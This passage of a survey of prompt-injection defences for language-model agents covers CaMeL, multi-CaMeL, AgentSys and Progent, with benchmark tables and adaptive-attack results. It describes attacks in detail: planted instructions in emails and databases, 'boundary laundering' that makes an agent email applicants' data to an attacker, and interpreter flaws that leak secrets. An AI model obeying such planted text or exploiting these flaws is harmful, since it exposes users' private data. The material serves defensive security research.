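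*CP-Guard* (2024) applies the idea to maps of the road seen from above, and *CP-uniGuard* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) extends it to object detection. Both methods sample a vehicle's teammates without needing to know in advance how likely each is to be malicious, and both score how much the teammates' results disagree with the vehicle's own.

That score makes the check a detector, and an attacker can train to stay below its threshold. The check is also weakest where cooperation is most useful, in places the vehicle's own sensors can't see. If a parked lorry hides a pedestrian, the vehicle can't refute a report that the space behind it is empty. A threshold strict enough to reject invented objects would also reject honest reports of hidden ones. Attackers can also target the vehicle's own sensors. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey, lists attacks that feed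 false signals to laser scanners.

*SafeCoop* (2025) combines majority agreement with a vehicle's own observations to check plain-language messages from other vehicles. One component compares each message with what the vehicle perceives. Another looks for messages that depart from the majority. Because this works against isolated liars but can fail against a coordinated forgery, the second component also compares each message with the vehicle's observations. An attacker who can pose as several vehicles would win a vote without compromising any real vehicle, but would still have to fool the receiving vehicle's camera about anything in its view. The vehicle could slow down in response to a report its camera can't confirm, but never speed up because of one.

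## Limiting what a message can cause

Restricting how a vehicle may react to unconfirmed reports limits the harm from a lie even if nobody detects it. Designers of language-model agents have applied the same idea. They assume some malicious messages will get past every filter, so they restrict what an agent can do after reading one.

The main example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on Willison's proposal in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023) to split an assistant into two language models. One model uses the tools, and a second model without tools reads any untrusted text so that the first never has to.

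### One request through CaMeL

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes a user who asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him of tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

1. The first model, the planner, reads the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
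2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels the text with its source and the people who may read it.
3. The second model reads the email and returns something in the format of an email address. It cannot call any tools.
4. The interpreter gives the address the same label as the email it came from.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a policy that allows only trusted recipients. If the address is unknown, the system can ask the user.

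Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The planner never reads the email, so it doesn't add a forwarding step to the program. The hidden text could still cause the second model to return the stranger's address instead of Bob's. Willison's original split would then have sent the reminder to the stranger, but CaMeL's policy stops it at step 5.

Tracking labels in this way is called information-flow control, a technique that dates from the 1970s. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, use two marks, U for untrusted and S for secret. A value computed from several others carries all of their marks:

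$$L\bigl(f(x_1,\dots,x_n)\bigr)=L(x_1)\cup\dots\cup L(x_n)$$

A summary of a web page and a bank statement therefore carries both the page's mark, U, and the statement's mark, S. A payment tool can refuse any recipient marked U, and an email tool can refuse to send anything marked S to an outsider. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that each policy in CaMeL is a Python function that receives the requested action, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny". Rewording a malicious text does not change the result, because the text's origin stays the same.

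### What the guarantee covers

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call CaMeL's main guarantee control-flow integrity. The user's request and other trusted information determine the program. Untrusted text can affect which of its branches run but cannot add a new one. If the program accepts a meeting when the calendar is free and declines it otherwise, a false calendar entry can change the answer, but it cannot make the agent delete the calendar.

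This guarantee offers little protection if the program already contains a branch for every tool. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policies switched off and asked it to follow the instructions in a file. The planner wrote a program with a branch for each tool, and the file's contents determined which branch ran, so an injected instruction could call any tool. Two attacks succeeded this way. With the policies on, CaMeL resisted the attack in all 588 runs that finished.

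CaMeL also does not check whether information is true. A poisoned document can still produce a misleading summary, which CaMeL is explicitly not designed to prevent. False data can also lead to harmful actions. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill and an attacker has changed the account number on it, the money can go to the attacker without any extra step in the program.

A policy could forbid payments to any account number that came from a file, but then the agent could not pay genuine bills either. Garby and colleagues' agent, Randori, lets the planner approve specific uses of untrusted data before the agent reads it. Randori resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks, and both that succeeded were forged payment requests in a file that the user had told the agent to act on. Removing the approvals blocked these attacks but made three of the sixteen user tasks impossible.

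### The cost in finished tasks

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites the original results for CaMeL on the AgentDojo benchmark. OpenAI's o3 model completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens with CaMeL. Two later studies, *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) and *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), found much larger drops in task completion with other models. The table shows the share of tasks completed when nobody attacked.

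| Model | Tested by | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Wen and colleagues | 63.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Ma and colleagues | 66.7% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Ma and colleagues | 77.2% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Ma and colleagues | 63.2% | 28.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Ma and colleagues | 70.2% | 40.4% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | Ma and colleagues | 89.5% | 38.6% |

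Some of the loss comes from the policies. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, Garby and colleagues found that turning on CaMeL's policies reduced the share of tasks it completed from 67% to 37.5% with one model and from 71% to 37.5% with another. There were only 16 tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain.

The rest comes from having to plan without seeing any data. An ordinary agent can read a search result and decide to search again, but CaMeL's planner has to anticipate the need for a second search. It also has to know the format of each tool's output in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies on 112 industrial tasks. The share completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Better models can therefore recover some of the loss from planning, but not the loss from tasks that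 a policy forbids.

### When one agent's data becomes another's instruction

CaMeL was designed for a single agent. In a team of agents, a message can contain both data and a request, and Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that CaMeL's guarantee can then fail even if every agent runs CaMeL.

Their team had a coordinator, an agent that read a database and an agent that sent notifications. The user asked the team to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, but an attacker had planted an instruction in the database. The first two agents treated the database text as data and followed their original programs. The coordinator then put the summary into a sentence asking the notification agent to send it. That agent treated the whole sentence as its user's request, so its planner read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

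Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove it is possible in any hierarchy of two or more such agents with at least one untrusted tool, if the agents can use a tool's result in a request to another agent.

Multi-CaMeL divides each message into an instruction and a set of named values. The interpreter rejects an instruction that depends on any tool's output. The receiving planner reads only the instruction, and its program can use the values without the planner seeing them. Values keep their labels when they pass between agents.

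The tests ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL's completion rate on the industrial tasks was 3.2 percentage points lower than that of separate CaMeL agents. Because the attacks were fixed, the argument that planted text cannot reach a planner is better evidence for multi-CaMeL than these results. That argument covers only hierarchies in which each agent takes requests from a single parent. Teams whose members all message one another, like most of the robot teams, would need a more general design.

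### AgentSys and structured results

An ordinary agent keeps everything it reads, so an injection can influence all its later decisions. Wen and colleagues found that in tasks with four tool calls, attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time when the injection arrived with the first tool result and 15.4% when it arrived with the second.

AgentSys keeps raw tool results away from the main agent. Before each call, the main agent lists the fields it wants back, such as a name and an email address. A temporary worker agent reads the result, fills in the fields and is discarded. The worker can call more tools if necessary. If a call could change something outside the system, a separate language model first compares it with the user's request, without seeing the raw results. If that model rejects the call, another model removes text that looks like instructions, and the worker tries again a limited number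 of times.

With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, AgentSys lowered the success rate of fixed attacks from 30.7% to 0.8%. It completed slightly more tasks than the undefended agent (64.4% compared with 63.5%) but used about four times as many tokens. Isolation alone lowered attack success to 2.2%, but the agent then completed only 56.1% of tasks.

Wen and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks. They wrote the first by hand to smuggle a malicious instruction into the worker's structured result. The second used PAIR, a method in which a language model repeatedly rewrites an attack based on how earlier versions failed.

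| Tasks | Fixed attack | Hand-made adaptive attack | Automatically refined attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 2.8% | 5.6% | 6.9% |
| Slack | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Travel | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Office work | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Average | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.1% |

Adaptation more than doubled the attack's success rate, but the rate was still low. A stronger search might do better, particularly on the banking tasks.

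AgentSys offers a weaker guarantee than CaMeL because most of its checks rely on language models. Ordinary code checks only that the worker's result is valid JSON, a standard format for structured data. A JSON text field can still contain an instruction.

Fields with a few permitted values are safer. If field *i* has *k<sub>i</sub>* possible values, the number of different messages is

$$k_1\times k_2\times\dots\times k_n$$

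Suppose a car's report says whether a road is clear (2 values), how many vehicles are on it (0 to 9) and which way they are heading (4 values), giving 80 possible messages. For any given situation in a simulator, a designer can find the most harmful message by trying all 80, rather than relying on a search that might get stuck and miss it. But an attacker can still send a false "clear", and cars cannot report anything the designer did not anticipate.

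### What sender authentication adds

Labels of origin are useful only if the receiver can tell who sent a message. In a common form of authentication, the sender and receiver share a secret key. The sender uses it to compute a short tag from the message, and the receiver repeats the computation. If someone without the key wrote or altered the message, the two tags will almost certainly differ. A blind guess at a 128-bit tag has a 1 in 2<sup>128</sup> chance of being right. The tag must also cover a step number or the time, or an attacker could resend an old message that is no longer true.

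Authentication stops outsiders from forging messages. If each real vehicle has its own key, it also stops an attacker from posing as several vehicles to win a vote. It does not stop a corrupted team member from sending false messages, because that agent has a valid key. In the team that Peters-Gill and colleagues attacked, every message came from a genuine agent. Authentication still helps a team deal with a corrupted member, since the others can count alerts by sender and cancel a suspect's key.

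### Permissions and human approval

A simpler restriction is to give an agent only the tools it needs for its task. Progent does this with rules about which tools an agent may call and with what arguments. Ordinary code enforces the rules, but a language model writes them and can loosen them as the task proceeds, so an attacker can try to trick that model into allowing harmful calls.

Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security company, tested this with the small model Qwen2.5-7B. Fixed attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without a defence and 4.2% with Progent. An attack written to persuade the rule-writing model succeeded only 2.6% of the time, perhaps because the persuasive wording also made the agent less likely to obey. With Progent, the share of tasks completed under fixed attacks fell from 45% to 27%, and each task took about fifteen times as many model calls.

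Permissions are harder to set when a task is open-ended. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of such tasks, Ma and colleagues found that Progent reduced the share of tasks GPT-4o-mini completed from 46.7% to 6.7%. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers who accept this kind of trade-off and recommend designs that stop agents from solving arbitrary tasks. Permissions also cannot prevent every misuse of a tool that the task requires.

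A system can ask the user to approve actions that its rules would otherwise block. But people who see many requests, nearly all harmless, start approving them without reading, a problem CaMeL's designers acknowledge. Willison mentions that even a security researcher fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged.

Some rules concern the order of actions, such as requiring approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. CaMeL checks each action only when the program reaches it, so it may detect a missing approval only after most of the work is done. Nikolaou and colleagues check every path through the program before it starts and give the planner an example of any violation so it can correct the program. Their check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

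### Adaptive attacks on rules

AutoDojo, the attack tool that barely improved on fixed attacks in the APEX study, has also been used against designs of this kind. In AutoDojo, a language model writes an injection, is given the number of times it worked and tries again, up to six times for each target. The model is not told which defence it faces. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini on 389 attack cases, with PIGuard, a learned filter, for comparison.

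| Defence | What it restricts | Tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | Text that looks malicious | 43.9% | 0% | 28.0% |
| DRIFT | Departures from a plan, partly judged by a language model | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Progent | Tools and their arguments | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | The origin of sensitive arguments | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
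| CaMeL | The program and the origin of arguments | 26.3% | 0% | 0% |

The adaptive attack sometimes did worse than the fixed one because Ma and colleagues did not let it reuse existing attacks. A real attacker could use whichever worked better. Even so, adaptation helped greatly against the learned filter and more than doubled the success rate against DRIFT, which relies partly on a language model's judgement. It did not help against the three defences that enforce their rules with ordinary code. (ROPE comes from some of the same researchers as AutoDojo.)

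Across all five models, CaMeL's worst result was seven successful attacks (1.8%), all in travel tasks. Some of these attacks may not have really succeeded. Garby and colleagues point out that AgentDojo can count an attack as successful when the agent merely quotes a hotel review.

The low rates partly reflect how little some of these agents do. When a user tells an agent to carry out whatever is on a to-do list, Progent and DRIFT often permit only tools that read information. That blocks both the attacker's action and any legitimate action on the list.

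### Errors in the rules and the code

AutoDojo's attacker only rewrites text, so AutoDojo does not test CaMeL's code for flaws. Garby and colleagues examined that code and found several.

One flaw in CaMeL lets a secret leak without its label. Suppose a program starts with two flags, A and B, both true. If the user's bank balance is above some limit, the program sets A to false. Then, if A is still true, it sets B to false. B therefore ends up true exactly when the balance is above the limit. In that case the program skips the line that changes B, so CaMeL never marks B as secret. An email sent only when B is true then reveals to an outsider that the balance is high.

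A second flaw is that the code that restarts a program after an error does not track labels, so whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret. Twenty such facts can identify one value among about a million. A third flaw makes untrusted text count as trusted when a program inserts it into a longer string.

An outsider does not write the program, so they can exploit the first flaw only if the planner happens to produce this kind of code. Multi-CaMeL inherits that flaw but does not restart failed programs. Garby and colleagues wrote their own interpreter and proved, in the proof-checking language Lean, that secret inputs cannot affect public outputs except through whether the program finishes. The proof rules out leaks like the first two, but it assumes that the initial labels are correct. If a user pastes an attacker's text into a request, the system will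 treat that text as trusted.

Attackers can get past a learned filter by rewording a message until its score falls, but rewording does not work against a rule based on where the text came from. To get past such a rule, they have to find a permitted action that does harm, get a false origin label attached to their text, or find an error in the code. Attackers may be able to exploit such an error every time and against everyone who uses the same software, but developers can usually fix it without retraining a model once they know about it.
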